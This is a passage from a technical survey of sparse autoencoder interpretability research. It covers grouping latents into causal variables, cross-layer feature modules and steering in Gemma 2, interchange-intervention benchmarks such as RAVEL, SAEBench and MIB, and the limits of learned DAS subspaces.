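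In the clearest examples, joint training split one latent into several. An ordinary latent for "too" covered both "too hot" and "me too", and after joint training each sense had its own latent. A latent for "let" split into suggestions, changes of topic and permission. On Gemma 2 9B, a latent for "cookies" split into one for baked cookies and one for browser cookies. The Gemma SAEs had not fully converged, and their effects on phi were small and mixed, so Levinson calls the Gemma results directional.

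In these examples the penalty separates senses, but the scores don't always improve with the split. The original "too" latent scored 0.727, and the two latents that replaced it scored 0.681 and 0.174. Levinson's evidence is also limited to firing patterns and descriptions. He ran no interventions to check whether the new latents change the model's output more selectively.

The penalty could make some variables harder to find. It would discourage a "blue square" latent, which is easy to rebuild from shared parts. But seven weekday latents around a circle are also easy to rebuild, because their directions all lie near one plane, so the penalty could push them out of the plane that Engels and colleagues used to find them. Levinson warns more generally that too strong a penalty separates directions even where their similarity reflects real structure in the data.

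### Whether there are atoms to find

Leask and colleagues doubted that any SAE contains a complete set of indivisible units. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, published in October, argue that such units may exist and that SAEs can find them, given enough latents and enough of them active at once. They suppose that a model's representation f(x) is exactly

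$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\, a_i,$$

with at most K of the M features active on any input. If these features occur in every combination, with freely varying strengths, Peng and colleagues prove that no other dictionary can reproduce every input with fewer active features. A smaller dictionary would need at least 2K active features on some inputs. The features z_i are then the atoms, in the sense that any rival description is longer, larger or identical.

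The colours and shapes violate this theorem's condition, because red and blue never occur together on one shape and their strengths are fixed in the example. The nine-latent dictionary therefore describes every input with one active latent instead of two. Values of one causal variable will generally violate the condition too, because they exclude each other. A separate theorem allows some exclusion, in families where a parent feature always occurs with exactly one of two children. Under that theorem, a sufficiently large and accurate SAE will have latents that are active on the same inputs as the parent and each child of the most common families.

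Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. For SAEs with 4,096 latents, about 70% of decoder directions had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE. The directions were therefore more stable than they would be if latents split endlessly, as is usually assumed. Nobody has yet repeated the test on the internal activations that Leask and colleagues studied.

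They explain blends by proposing that a learned direction can be a "molecule", a weighted sum of atoms. For example, an SAE with 512 latents had one latent for all words starting with "a". With 2,048 latents, the general latent was active on only 24% to 39% of words starting with "ab", "ap" and "as", while separate latents each mixed the general direction with one of these prefixes. With 131,072 latents, the general latent was again active on at least 93% of these words, alongside latents for the individual prefixes.

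The larger SAEs also had more latents active per text, 128 at the largest size and 32 at the smallest. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use the larger number of active latents, the temporary loss of the general latent disappeared. This suggests that a tight limit on active latents causes much of the blending. The GPT-2 SAE with the Einstein latent had about 42 active per token, so its combinations may partly reflect such a limit.

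If the theory holds for language models' internal activations, larger dictionaries would change which grouping signals are useful. Among the latents that best detected prefixes starting with "a", the median cosine fell from 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 latents to 0.008 in one with 131,072. Latents for related values would then share almost no direction for a cosine threshold or a meta-SAE to detect. But a restored parent latent fires with each of its children, so co-firing can link them, as the hub did for the weekdays in GPT-2. Peng and colleagues used correlated activity to extract 114,762 parent–child pairs from one of their largest SAEs, including a chain from music to jazz to John Coltrane.

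## Linking features across layers: countries, words and relations in Gemma 2

Every group so far has come from a single SAE trained on a single layer. A model uses many layers to answer a question about China's capital, but each layer's SAE has its own dictionary, so the latents for China in an early layer are different from those in a later one. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) linked latents across the layers of Gemma 2 2B into groups, or modules. They then tried to change Gemma's answers by switching off one module and turning up another.

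### From a prompt to a module

The method works on one prompt at a time. A typical prompt states the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, then ends with "The capital city of China is". Deng and colleagues ran it through Gemma with public SAEs of 16,384 latents per layer, and kept every latent that was among the five most active in its layer on at least one token. For each kept latent i in one layer and j in the next, they computed the Pearson correlation over the prompt's tokens,

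$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t (z_i(t) - \bar z_i)(z_j(t) - \bar z_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (z_i(t) - \bar z_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (z_j(t) - \bar z_j)^2}},$$

and linked the two if it exceeded 0.9. They then removed every latent that is active on more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus, according to Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE latents, and any latent left without a link. The connected components of what remains are the modules.

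The single-layer methods count co-firing over thousands of documents or more, whereas this correlation is computed over a few dozen tokens. In a text this short, a latent for China is probably active on only one token, and its correlation with any other latent active only on that token is exactly 1, whatever the other latent represents. Much of the sorting therefore depends on which of the three example countries each latent is active on. The table uses a hypothetical latent that is active only on "China", in a 30-token prompt where each country is one token.

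| Where a latent in the next layer is active | Correlation | Linked |
|---|---|---|
| China only | 1.00 | Yes |
| China, and Peru at half the strength | 0.89 | No |
| China, South Korea and Saudi Arabia equally | 0.56 | No |
| All four countries equally | 0.47 | No |

A latent for Asia would stay out of the China module because two of the examples are also in Asia, but a latent for Europe could be included in the France module because none of the examples is in Europe. The prompts about currencies and languages use the same three countries, so comparing them would not reveal this problem.

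A high correlation also doesn't show that the earlier latent causes the later one. Each layer of Gemma adds its output to the activation it receives, so the same information can appear in several layers' dictionaries because it persists. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, instead train the sparse features at each layer to predict those at the next, in eight models that include Gemma 2 2B. Their method requires new dictionaries for every layer, whereas Deng and colleagues could use existing SAEs and a handful of prompts.

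### One module per value

Each prompt combines a concept, such as China, with a relation, such as "capital city". Deng and colleagues used three tasks: the capital, currency and language of 10 countries; the translation of 11 English words into three languages; and the synonym, antonym, past tense, capitalization and first letter of 8 verbs. Gemma answers all these prompts correctly without intervention.

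For each prompt, they ablated one module at a time and measured the change in Gemma's next-token predictions using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Usually only two or three modules had a large effect. For the prompt about China's capital, one of these represented the country and another the relation.

The China module from the capital prompt was identical to the one from the currency prompt, and the language modules from prompts about China and Nigeria differed only in a few links. Deng and colleagues therefore defined the final China module as the part common to all three relations, and the final "capital" module as the part common to all ten countries. With C(c, r) for the module that represents country c in the prompt about relation r, and D(c, r) for the one that represents the relation,

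$$M_{China} = \bigcap_{r} C(China, r), \qquad M_{capital} = \bigcap_{c} D(c, capital).$$

China and Nigeria then serve as two values of the variable "country", and "capital" and "language" as two values of "relation".

The procedure doesn't have to link latents that are never active together, such as those for China and Nigeria, which never appear in the same prompt. The researchers made the two countries alternatives by putting both on a list of countries. The method therefore finds the latents that carry each value, but the user has to supply the variable.

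An experiment in the appendix suggests how modules might be joined automatically. Deng and colleagues clustered the modules for 26 animals by how many latents they shared. The clusters recovered the animals' classes accurately, but made some notable mistakes in the orders and families. Gemma could not do the task perfectly, so they left the experiment out of the main results. The modules also changed with the question. The module for an animal's class was generally contained in the one for its order, which was contained in the one for its family.

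Extracting the modules was fully automatic, but deciding which ones represented "China" or "capital" was not. Descriptions of the latents were a poor guide. None of the modules from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain, and some for "beautiful" included latents described as being about Scotland. For country facts, the researchers ablated candidate modules, looked at Gemma's new top predictions, and picked the modules whose removal changed the answer in the most orderly way. They selected modules differently for the other two tasks.

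| Task | Modules chosen for each value | Treatment of different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Country facts | One | Keep the part common to all |
| Translation | Several, merged | Keep the part common to all |
| Verbs | Several, merged | Use a separate module for each verb and relation |

The last row shows a problem with the verb modules. If "break" has one module in questions about its past tense and another in questions about its first letter, no fixed group of features represents the value "break". Deng and colleagues chose the modules this way because it gave the best steering results. They believe a simple rule could replace the manual steps by taking the modules with the largest effect that recur across prompts and keeping what they have in common, but they have not tested it.

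Ablation alone gives some evidence that the China module represents the country and the capital module represents the relation. On the prompt about China's capital, Gemma normally gives Beijing a probability of 97%. Without the China module, its top predictions were Madrid (39%), Warsaw and Rome, which are all capitals of other countries. Without the capital module, its top predictions were "the", "China" and Beijing, none above 12%.

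### Changing the country, the relation or both

To steer Gemma from China to Nigeria, Deng and colleagues set the latents of the China module to zero and raised those of the Nigeria module. At each layer, the edited activation is

$$x_{new} = \sum_{i \notin M_{China}} z_i\, d_i + \alpha \sum_{i \in M_{Nigeria}} z_i^{max}\, d_i + b,$$

where z_i^max is the latent's highest activation in the prompts used to find the modules and α is the steering strength. They steered on differently worded prompts, which asked the question directly without examples. An edit succeeded if Gemma's answer, of at most five tokens, contained an accepted answer for the new country or relation.

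| What the edit changes | Country facts | Translation | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

Turning up the Nigeria module changed the model's answers about China's capital, currency and language to Abuja, the naira and English. This is good evidence that the module represents the country, because a module that represented a finished answer would produce the same one for all three questions. Success is trivial in 12 of the 270 concept edits, because France, Germany and Spain share the euro and English is the accepted language for Nigeria, the UK and the US. Without those edits, the success rate would still be at least 95%. The results also held in the larger Gemma 2 9B, with success rates of 93%, 97% and 92% for the three kinds of edit.

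Changing both the country and the relation always worked when the target was a capital, but succeeded in only 22% of cases when the target was Japan's currency and 50% when it was China's language.

In the translation task, the success of steering depended heavily on the target word. When only the word changed, steering to "learn" and "love" always worked, while steering to "fish" and "here" worked 47% of the time. When the language changed too, the success rate for "fish" fell to 10%. Steering away from "fish" often produced words connected with water. With "here" as the target, Gemma gave the Spanish and German words for "sea", and with "run" it gave a Spanish word for "river". Deng and colleagues suggest that other latents about water remained active after the ablation. Missing those latents would be the same error as leaving the Monday latent out of the weekday group.

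Steering to the verb "possess" succeeded in 6% of cases and to "sink" in 20%, compared with 83% for "like". Replacing "possess" or "sink" with other verbs also led to failures. Steering from "break" and "hide" to "sink" in the past tense gave "sought" and "slid", so the "sink" module may represent words that begin with S more than the verb itself.

The overall success rate of 23% for relations between verbs combines very different results. Steering to "first letter" worked in 81% of cases and to "capitalize" in 31%, but steering to the synonym, antonym or past tense never worked. Tuning the strength separately for each relation raised the success rate for the past tense to only 3% and left synonyms and antonyms at zero. In many of these failures, the model produced irrelevant or unintelligible text. Deng and colleagues think attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between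 tokens, may handle such relations better than a set of latents can.

The capitalization module shows that a group of features can affect the output without representing the proposed value. Turning it up on a question about the past tense produced "The Past Tense Of The Word". Gemma capitalized the first letter of each word but did not capitalize the verb it was asked about, so the module seems to control output style.

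### Single latents and other tasks

Deng and colleagues tested whether whole modules were necessary by using only one latent for each country and relation, the one whose ablation changed Gemma's predictions most. On country facts, success fell to 83% for concepts alone, 83% for relations alone and 75% for both together, so one latent per country or relation achieves most of the modules' effect. The gap may overstate the benefit of grouping, because a single latent makes a smaller total change than a module at the same strength, and the paper doesn't describe a separate search for the best strength for single latents.

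They also ablated the modules of one task and measured Gemma's accuracy on all three tasks, excluding questions about the same combination of concept and relation.

| Ablated modules | Country facts | Translation | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Verbs | 73% | 64% | 63% |

The country modules are specific by this test, but the verb modules contain latents that Gemma depends on for a much wider range of tasks, which helps explain the poor steering results. The test covers only ablation, and only on tasks that have little in common. It would not detect a latent for Europe in the France module, because none of the questions are about continents.

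### Why steering is weaker evidence than a swap

The success rate resembles interchange intervention accuracy in that both count how often an edited model gives the answer that a causal model predicts, but the edits differ. Deng and colleagues tried strengths in steps of 0.05 up to 1 and reported the results for the strength that gave the most successes. The table shows that only a narrow range of strengths is useful.

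| Strength | New country | New word to translate | New verb | New relation, country facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 87% | 75% | 48% | 17% |
| 0.10 | 96% | 51% | 30% | 60% |
| 0.20 | 54% | 9% | 6% | 67% |
| 0.40 | 15% | 0% | 8% | 93% |
| 1.00 | 18% | 3% | 6% | 63% |

They chose the strength on the same prompts they used for the final scores, so the scores are somewhat optimistic. Kaneko and colleagues avoided this in their steering experiments by choosing strengths on separate development data and using the test data only for the final results.

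The larger problem is that choosing the steering strength freely can hide a defect in the group. The SAE may represent China with many latents, some of which the top-five rule and the 1% limit discard. In a swap, the discarded latents would keep their old values and might keep the model answering Beijing. A steering experiment can outweigh their effect by pushing harder on the remaining latents, just as Delisle and Tan's edit succeeded far more often at double strength.

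The strengths in the table also don't correspond to natural activation levels. Even a strength of 0.1 can add up across layers, because if the edit raises a latent at one layer, the next layer receives that change and the edit adds to it again. Some country modules span nearly all the layers, while the relation modules for country facts occupy only the last quarter to half. This accumulation could explain why countries needed a strength of 0.1 and relations 0.4, although Deng and colleagues did not test this.

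Even where the total is about right, the edit may create a combination of latent activations that Gemma never produces by itself. It raises every latent in the module by the same fraction of that latent's own maximum, and those maxima may come from different tokens or prompts. The edit also replaces each layer's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, which discards the error term. This is another departure from the model's normal state, though the 100% scores in the ablation test suggest that it does little damage on these tasks.

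Unnatural activations matter because they can produce the right answer through a mechanism that natural inputs don't use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with a four-number activation h, three units and two classes, A and B. The class is A when the units' outputs sum to a positive number. The third unit computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), which is zero on every natural input.

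| Activation h | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first input (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second input (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, first input (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, second input (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first input, shifted towards A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row shows the result of adding the difference between the two class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to an input from class B. The network's output changes to A, as the experimenter predicted, but only through a unit that does not contribute to its normal decisions.

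How often this happens in language models is less clear. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted units of this kind in four pretrained models, so they knew which successful edits depended on those units. The edits included shifts between class averages at up to five times their natural size. An edited activation's distance from natural ones did not reliably identify these false successes. On a task about "he" and "she", two common distance measures did worse than chance in every model.

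In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, however, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on units outside their natural range. For one optimised method in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful edits on verb agreement did. The check can miss unnatural combinations of units that are each within their natural range, and Liu and Chen did not apply it to Gemma or to SAE latents. There is no particular reason to think the Nigeria module works by such a route, but the steering results can't rule it out.

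### What a swap of the modules would involve

In a true swap, the Nigeria values would come from a run of Gemma on a real question about Nigeria. Suppose the base prompt asks for the capital of China and the source prompt asks for the currency of Nigeria. The answer should change to "Abuja" if the group encodes the country, or to "naira" if it encodes the finished answer. Ten countries give 90 ordered pairs. Each pair can be tested with three relations for the base and the other two for the source, which makes 540 tests. Removing those where the base already has the predicted answer leaves 516.

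The group should be the same in every test, so it would consist of all ten country modules. Copying its values from source to base would lower the China latents and raise the Nigeria latents to their levels in the Nigeria prompt, so no one would have to specify which country to remove. This isn't yet possible for the verbs, because their modules differ from one relation to another. A researcher would first have to choose one group to use for all the relations.

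The next step is to align tokens between the source and base prompts. Gemma's latents for the country may be active at the country's name and at later tokens, so each source value has to be copied to the token with the same role in the base prompt. This is fairly easy with the steering prompts because they end in identical words, although the currency question has one fewer word before the country's name than the other two. Swapping the relation is harder because "capital city" and "currency" have different numbers of words.

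The edit then runs through the layers in order. At layer ℓ, with G_ℓ for the group's latents there,

$$x_{new}^{\ell} = x^{\ell} + \sum_{i \in G_\ell} \big(z_i^{\ell}(source) - z_i^{\ell}(x^{\ell})\big)\, d_i^{\ell}.$$

Here x^ℓ is the activation after the edits to earlier layers, and the second term in the bracket is the latent's value in x^ℓ, not in the original base run. The two values can differ because earlier edits carry forward. Suppose a China latent has a value of 4.0 in the base run, edits to earlier layers have lowered it to 0.5, and its source value is zero. Subtracting 0.5 removes what is left, whereas subtracting 4.0 would leave the latent's direction with a coefficient of −3.5, which no prompt produces. The formula has no strength parameter to tune, and it keeps the error term of x^ℓ.

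Using values from real source runs makes unnatural activations less of a problem but doesn't eliminate them. Grant and colleagues show that if natural activations fill a disc of radius r, combining one coordinate from a point on the edge with the other coordinate from a different edge point can give a point outside the disc, 1.41r from the centre. A swapped Gemma activation also combines parts of two runs.

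Two comparisons would make the result easier to interpret. Swapping only the strongest latent for each country, at its natural level, would show how much the rest of the module contributes. Asking Gemma about the continent as well, as Chaudhary and Geiger did for cities, would show whether the swap also changed a latent such as the one for Europe, if Gemma represents the continent separately at the edited layers.

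## Swapping groups between inputs: what the tests show

A few studies have copied SAE latents from one real input to another at their natural levels, a test that has not yet been run on the Gemma modules. Most of these studies use the dataset from *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024). In all of them, researchers chose the latents using labels or the swap results themselves. The scores therefore measure how well a dictionary can isolate a variable when someone already knows what to look for, and are only indirect evidence about automatic grouping.

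### Changing one attribute and keeping the rest

The RAVEL dataset lists each city's country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. It also covers Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with four or five attributes. The base prompt is an incomplete sentence about one attribute, such as "Paris is in the continent of". The source prompt can just mention another city, as in "Tokyo is a large city". The experimenter copies a group's feature values from the source to the base at the last token of the city's name. If the group encodes the continent, the model should now complete the base prompt with "Asia". With the same swap, a base prompt about the language spoken in Paris should still produce "French".

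For a target attribute A, Cause is the share of prompts about A on which the answer changes to the source's value. Iso (for isolation) is the share of prompts about another attribute on which the answer stays at the base's value, averaged over the other attributes. The overall score is the mean of the two:

$$\text{Disentangle}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{Cause}(A) + \text{Iso}(A)\big].$$

Chaudhary and Geiger's paired questions about Toronto follow the same scheme with two attributes. The next table uses invented percentages to show what happens as the group of features for the country attribute grows.

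| Latents copied | Country changed (Cause) | Continent kept | Language kept | Iso | Mean of Cause and Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| One per country | 50 | 96 | 94 | 95 | 72.5 |
| A second one per country added | 74 | 92 | 80 | 86 | 80 |
| Latents for languages added | 85 | 90 | 30 | 60 | 72.5 |
| All | 96 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 58 |

With one latent per country, half the swaps fail because other latents still encode the old country. Adding a second latent per country removes much of that remaining information. Adding the language latents raises Cause again, because a city whose residents speak French looks more like a city in France. However, it also changes most answers about language. Copying everything leaves the continent unchanged in 30% of cases only because some pairs of cities share a continent.

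The mean doesn't distinguish an incomplete group from one that includes too much. The second and fourth rows both score 72.5, with opposite faults. An edit that does nothing still scores 50. Huang and colleagues found the same trade-off in real groups. As they enlarged the edited part from about 1% of the available dimensions to about half, Cause generally rose and Iso generally fell.

### SAE latents against neurons and learned subspaces

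Huang and colleagues ran their comparison on Llama2-7B. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents, using 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each kind of entity. To choose latents for an attribute, they trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute's value from the latents' activations, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. They kept the latents with substantial weights. This selection is supervised, because the classifier needs labels such as the correct country of every city. They chose principal components in the same way.

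Their strongest competitor was distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a subspace from the swaps themselves. It starts with k random perpendicular directions of length one, the rows of a matrix W, and copies the source's position within their span:

$$x_{new} = x_{base} + W^{T}W\,(x_{source} - x_{base}).$$

The model runs on x_new, and training adjusts W to make the answer the swap should produce more likely, for example "Asia" after a swap from Tokyo to Paris. The model's own weights stay fixed. Standard DAS trains only for Cause. Huang and colleagues added a multi-task version, which also trains on prompts about the other attributes, whose answers should stay the same.

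Each method was tested on new entities and, separately, on new prompt wordings. The scores are percentages, averaged over all attributes and entity types.

| Part of the activation copied | How they chose it | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | No choice needed | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | Classifier trained on labels | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE latents | Classifier trained on labels | 48.6 | 46.8 |
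| Neurons | Mask trained on swaps | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS subspace | Trained on swaps | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS subspace | Trained on swaps for both scores | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The SAE latents scored higher than principal components but lower than neurons, and about the same as an untouched model would. The results for individual attributes show why. On new cities, the language group had almost no effect, changing the language in only 5% of tests and leaving other attributes alone in 92%. The country group changed the country in 70% of tests but left other attributes alone in only 40%. Multi-task DAS changed the country slightly less often, in 66% of tests, but left other attributes alone in 83%.

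These SAEs are weak by current standards, and Huang and colleagues replaced the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction, so reconstruction errors also lowered the scores. They also used swap results to select the neurons but not the latents, which gave the neurons an advantage. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about SAEs in general, but better evidence that latents can predict a variable without controlling it.

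A comparison within the same study supports this. At layer 7, a linear classifier could identify the continent of an unfamiliar city with 96% accuracy. Huang and colleagues also tested a method that finds the subspace a linear classifier needs to identify the attribute. At layer 16, swapping that subspace changed the continent in only 21% of tests, whereas swapping the DAS subspace changed it in 86%. The classifier accuracy and the swap results come from different layers, so they can be compared only approximately, but they suggest that grouping latents by the information they carry about a value may not find the ones that change it when swapped.

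Some attributes may not be fully separable in the model. All five supervised methods had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude. Swapping the subspace that standard DAS learned for continent also changed the time zone in 62% of tests. A low Iso score can therefore result from how the model stores facts or from a badly chosen group, which is a reason to report a learned subspace alongside any group of latents.

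### Letting swap results choose the latents

Later benchmarks gave SAE latents the same help as neurons. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, included a version of RAVEL in a suite of eight evaluations for SAEs. They selected latents with a trained mask, as Chaudhary and Geiger had done. Each latent has an adjustable number m_i, and its activation after the swap is a blend of the two inputs:

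$$z_i^{new} = (1-\mu_i)\, z_i(base) + \mu_i\, z_i(source), \qquad \mu_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m_i/T}}.$$

Training adjusts every m_i to make the predicted answers more likely, while T falls towards zero. A latent with m_i = 2 takes 88% of its value from the source at T = 1 and nearly all of it at T = 0.1. By the end of training, nearly every latent is either fully in the group or fully out of it.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the mask on 7,000 examples about cities and Nobel laureates, half of which required the answer to change and half of which required it to stay the same. They scored the mask on 3,000 other examples. For reference, they also trained DAS and a mask together, which scored 0.87.

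Recent SAEs score well below this. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the same test on a public SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 latents, and obtained 0.706. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), an SAE trained on the same layer with 50 million tokens averaged 0.717 over five training runs (Cause 0.698, Iso 0.736). If an edit that does nothing scores 0.5, these SAEs improve on it by a little over half as much as the learned subspace does.

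Chanin also repeated the test five times on one SAE, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation was 0.001 for the overall score but 0.019 for Cause. Since the overall score is the mean of Cause and Iso, Iso must have fallen by almost as much as Cause rose. The balance between the two apparently varied slightly with each run's mask. In Chanin's analysis, a difference between two single runs is reliable only if it is at least about 0.075 in Cause, or 0.004 in the overall score.

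Karvonen and colleagues usually add the SAE's error term back after editing latents, but they left it out for RAVEL because including it lowered both Cause and the overall score, the latter often by about 0.02. This is probably because the base's error term still contains some information about the old city. The effect is small, but these scores come from a model running on the SAE's reconstruction without the error term, whereas the group swap described earlier keeps it.

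SAEs with more active latents per token tended to do better. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a tight limit on active latents forces several concepts into one latent, as in the "blue square" example. In the usual range of sparsity, Matryoshka SAEs had the best RAVEL scores, and on several other measures of separation they were the only design that improved as the dictionary grew. Karvonen and colleagues also caution that changing a few important latents can change an answer even when many others encode the same concept, so a high Cause score is weak evidence that a group is complete.

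In their benchmark MIB, Mueller and colleagues used the same method to select among SAE latents, neurons and principal components. For each type, they trained a mask on pairs of inputs to choose which ones to copy for each variable. The table gives interchange intervention accuracy in Gemma 2 2B, as a percentage, at each method's best layer. The first three columns concern cities, and the last concerns the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question.

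| Part of the activation copied | Continent | Country | Language | Option position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 85 | 67 | 70 | 93 |
| Neurons | 71 | 65 | 58 | 84 |
| Principal components | 70 | 53 | 56 | 81 |
| SAE latents | 72 | 56 | 59 | 65 |
| All of it | 62 | 57 | 56 | 77 |

Half of the city prompts required a changed answer, so doing nothing would again score about 50. SAE latents performed about as well as neurons for continent and language but clearly worse for country. For the position of the correct option, copying selected latents worked less well than copying the entire activation. Mueller and colleagues concluded that SAE latents are no better than neurons as units for locating a known variable. The multiple-choice task had only about 100 training examples, which may have been too few to learn a mask over thousands of latents.

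This result sets a rough limit on what automatic grouping can achieve. A clustering method applied to the same dictionary has to choose from the same latents without seeing any swap results, so it is unlikely to do much better than a mask trained to pass the test, at least on values that occurred in training. A cluster could still beat the mask, because mask training can settle on a poor selection. But since even a trained mask reaches only 56% for the country, a cluster's low score may be due more to the SAE than to the grouping criterion.

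### Latents that point the right way but never fire

A latent's decoder direction determines what it adds when it is active, and the encoder determines when it is active. In a July audit, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) examined the gap between the two. Because nobody knows the true features of a language model, Bal began with a small artificial network that compresses 32 features into eight numbers. Each feature is zero on 95% of inputs. After training, the network represented 22 features well and had dropped the other ten.

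Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the eight numbers and compared a good SAE, which kept four latents active at a time, with a deliberately degraded one, which kept 13. Each feature's match was the latent whose decoder direction had the highest cosine with it, ignoring the sign. Bal then presented inputs containing only that feature, ablated the matched latent and measured ablation specificity:

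$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{average drop in the feature's own output}}{\text{average absolute change in the other outputs}}.$$

If the feature's output falls by 0.8 and the others move by 0.005 on average, the specificity is 160. A value near 1 means the latent affects unrelated features about as much as its own.

In the first run, the median specificity was 168.8 for the good SAE and exactly zero for the degraded one. With both SAEs pooled, cosine correlated with the logarithm of specificity at 0.657, so a better match in direction usually meant a more specific effect. But cosine accounted for only about 43% of the variation in log specificity (0.657 squared).

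The zeros came from latents that never fired. In the degraded SAE, the matched latent stayed inactive for 17 of the 22 features (77%), even when the feature was the only one present. The 77% is a share of all 22 matches, although Bal's abstract presents it as a share of the latents that passed the usual standard for a match, a cosine of at least 0.90. Only one of the 17 inactive latents passed that standard. The result from the good SAE is more troubling for methods based on direction, because two of its 22 latents never fired for their feature even though both had cosines above 0.9999.

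Bal traced such cases to pairs of features that point in opposite directions. The SAE had learned one latent for both, and because activations can't be negative, it fired for only one of them. Setting the latent to a negative value still raised the other feature's output with high specificity, so the direction was usable for that feature even though the encoder never activated the latent for it.

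The same arrangement would spoil an interchange intervention. Suppose "hot" is the vector d, "cold" is −d, and the SAE has a single latent that fires at 1.0 for hot and does not fire for cold. On a cold input, all of −d then ends up in the error term.

| Swap | Base activation | Change in the latent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot into cold | −d | +1.0 | 0 |
| Cold into hot | d | −1.0 | 0 |

Both swaps stop halfway. No choice of latents could repair this, because the SAE has no latent that represents cold.

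Silent latents also matter for groups formed by decoder angle or shared subspace. A latent that is inactive in both source and base contributes nothing to a swap, so a cluster can seem to have a latent for every value and still fail to transfer some values. A quick check before any intervention is to run the encoder on examples of each value and confirm that at least one latent in the group activates.

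The audit's numbers are less certain than the mechanism. When Bal reran the experiment with settings meant to make it exactly repeatable, the share of features with a cosine of at least 0.90 in the degraded SAE rose from about 11% to 82% (18 of 22), though three of those 18 had silent latents. Bal attributes the change to the rerun converging to different weights, which would make the 77% specific to one training run. Among latents that fired in the rerun, the correlation between cosine and specificity was 0.859 for the good SAE and 0.471 for the degraded one, so the pooled figure of 0.657 may describe neither kind of SAE well. Bal used one seed per SAE in the rerun and tested features only in isolation.

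Bal also tried the audit on a public SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative prompts each. Only seven concepts had a latent with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of the seven latents never fired. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, which suggests some of the estimated directions were poor. Seven latents are too few to estimate how common silent matches are in language models. Ablation is also an easier test than a swap, because it removes a value without supplying another.

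### Whether a trained subspace reflects the model

DAS performs best in these comparisons, but because it learns from the outcome of the swap, it may force the right answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

A two-number activation (a, b) shows how. Suppose that a is −1 for singular subjects and +1 for plural ones, but no later layer uses it. Later layers do choose the verb by b, but b is zero on every natural input at this layer, because the model carries the subject's number by another route. Swapping a alone has no effect on the output, and swapping b alone changes nothing because b is the same in both inputs. DAS can learn the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) instead. The plural source is further along it than the singular base by 1.41, so the swap adds (1, 1) to the base:

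$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

Now b is 1, and the verb becomes plural. The swap used information from one coordinate to control another, but neither coordinate carried the variable in the model's own computation.

Testing on new cities or new wordings guards against a subspace that overfits its training examples, but it can't rule out the diagonal direction, which would work on every new sentence too. A larger subspace allows more such solutions, and for most attributes Huang and colleagues got better scores with 512 or 2,048 of the 4,096 dimensions than with smaller subspaces.

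The reply is that the diagonal direction requires one coordinate that nothing uses and another that never varies. In a real network, most directions that matter have some part that the next layer ignores, so finding such a part doesn't invalidate a successful swap. DAS also fails when the evidence for a variable is weak. Mueller and colleagues found that DAS scored at most 35% for the carry in two-digit addition in Gemma 2 2B, no better than chance. A method that could impose any variable on any activation should have succeeded there.

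This reply is reasonable for a linear subspace but becomes weaker as the learned map becomes more flexible. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition based on MIB, non-linear methods were substantially better at locating causal variables. These methods may have found variables stored in curved arrangements, or they may have had more ways to produce the desired output. Liu and Chen's results for one optimised method in Qwen2.5-7B show that the second possibility is a realistic concern.

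The practical check is to split the swapped vector into the part that later layers respond to and the rest, and to test each separately by seeing whether natural inputs differ in the first part. In the example they don't, because b is always zero.

This objection applies less to automatic groups. SAE training fixes the decoder directions before anyone runs a swap, and a criterion such as co-activation does not use the model's answers. If a group formed this way and a DAS subspace both scored 70%, the group's score would be stronger evidence that the model uses the proposed variable.

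### A fair comparison of grouping criteria

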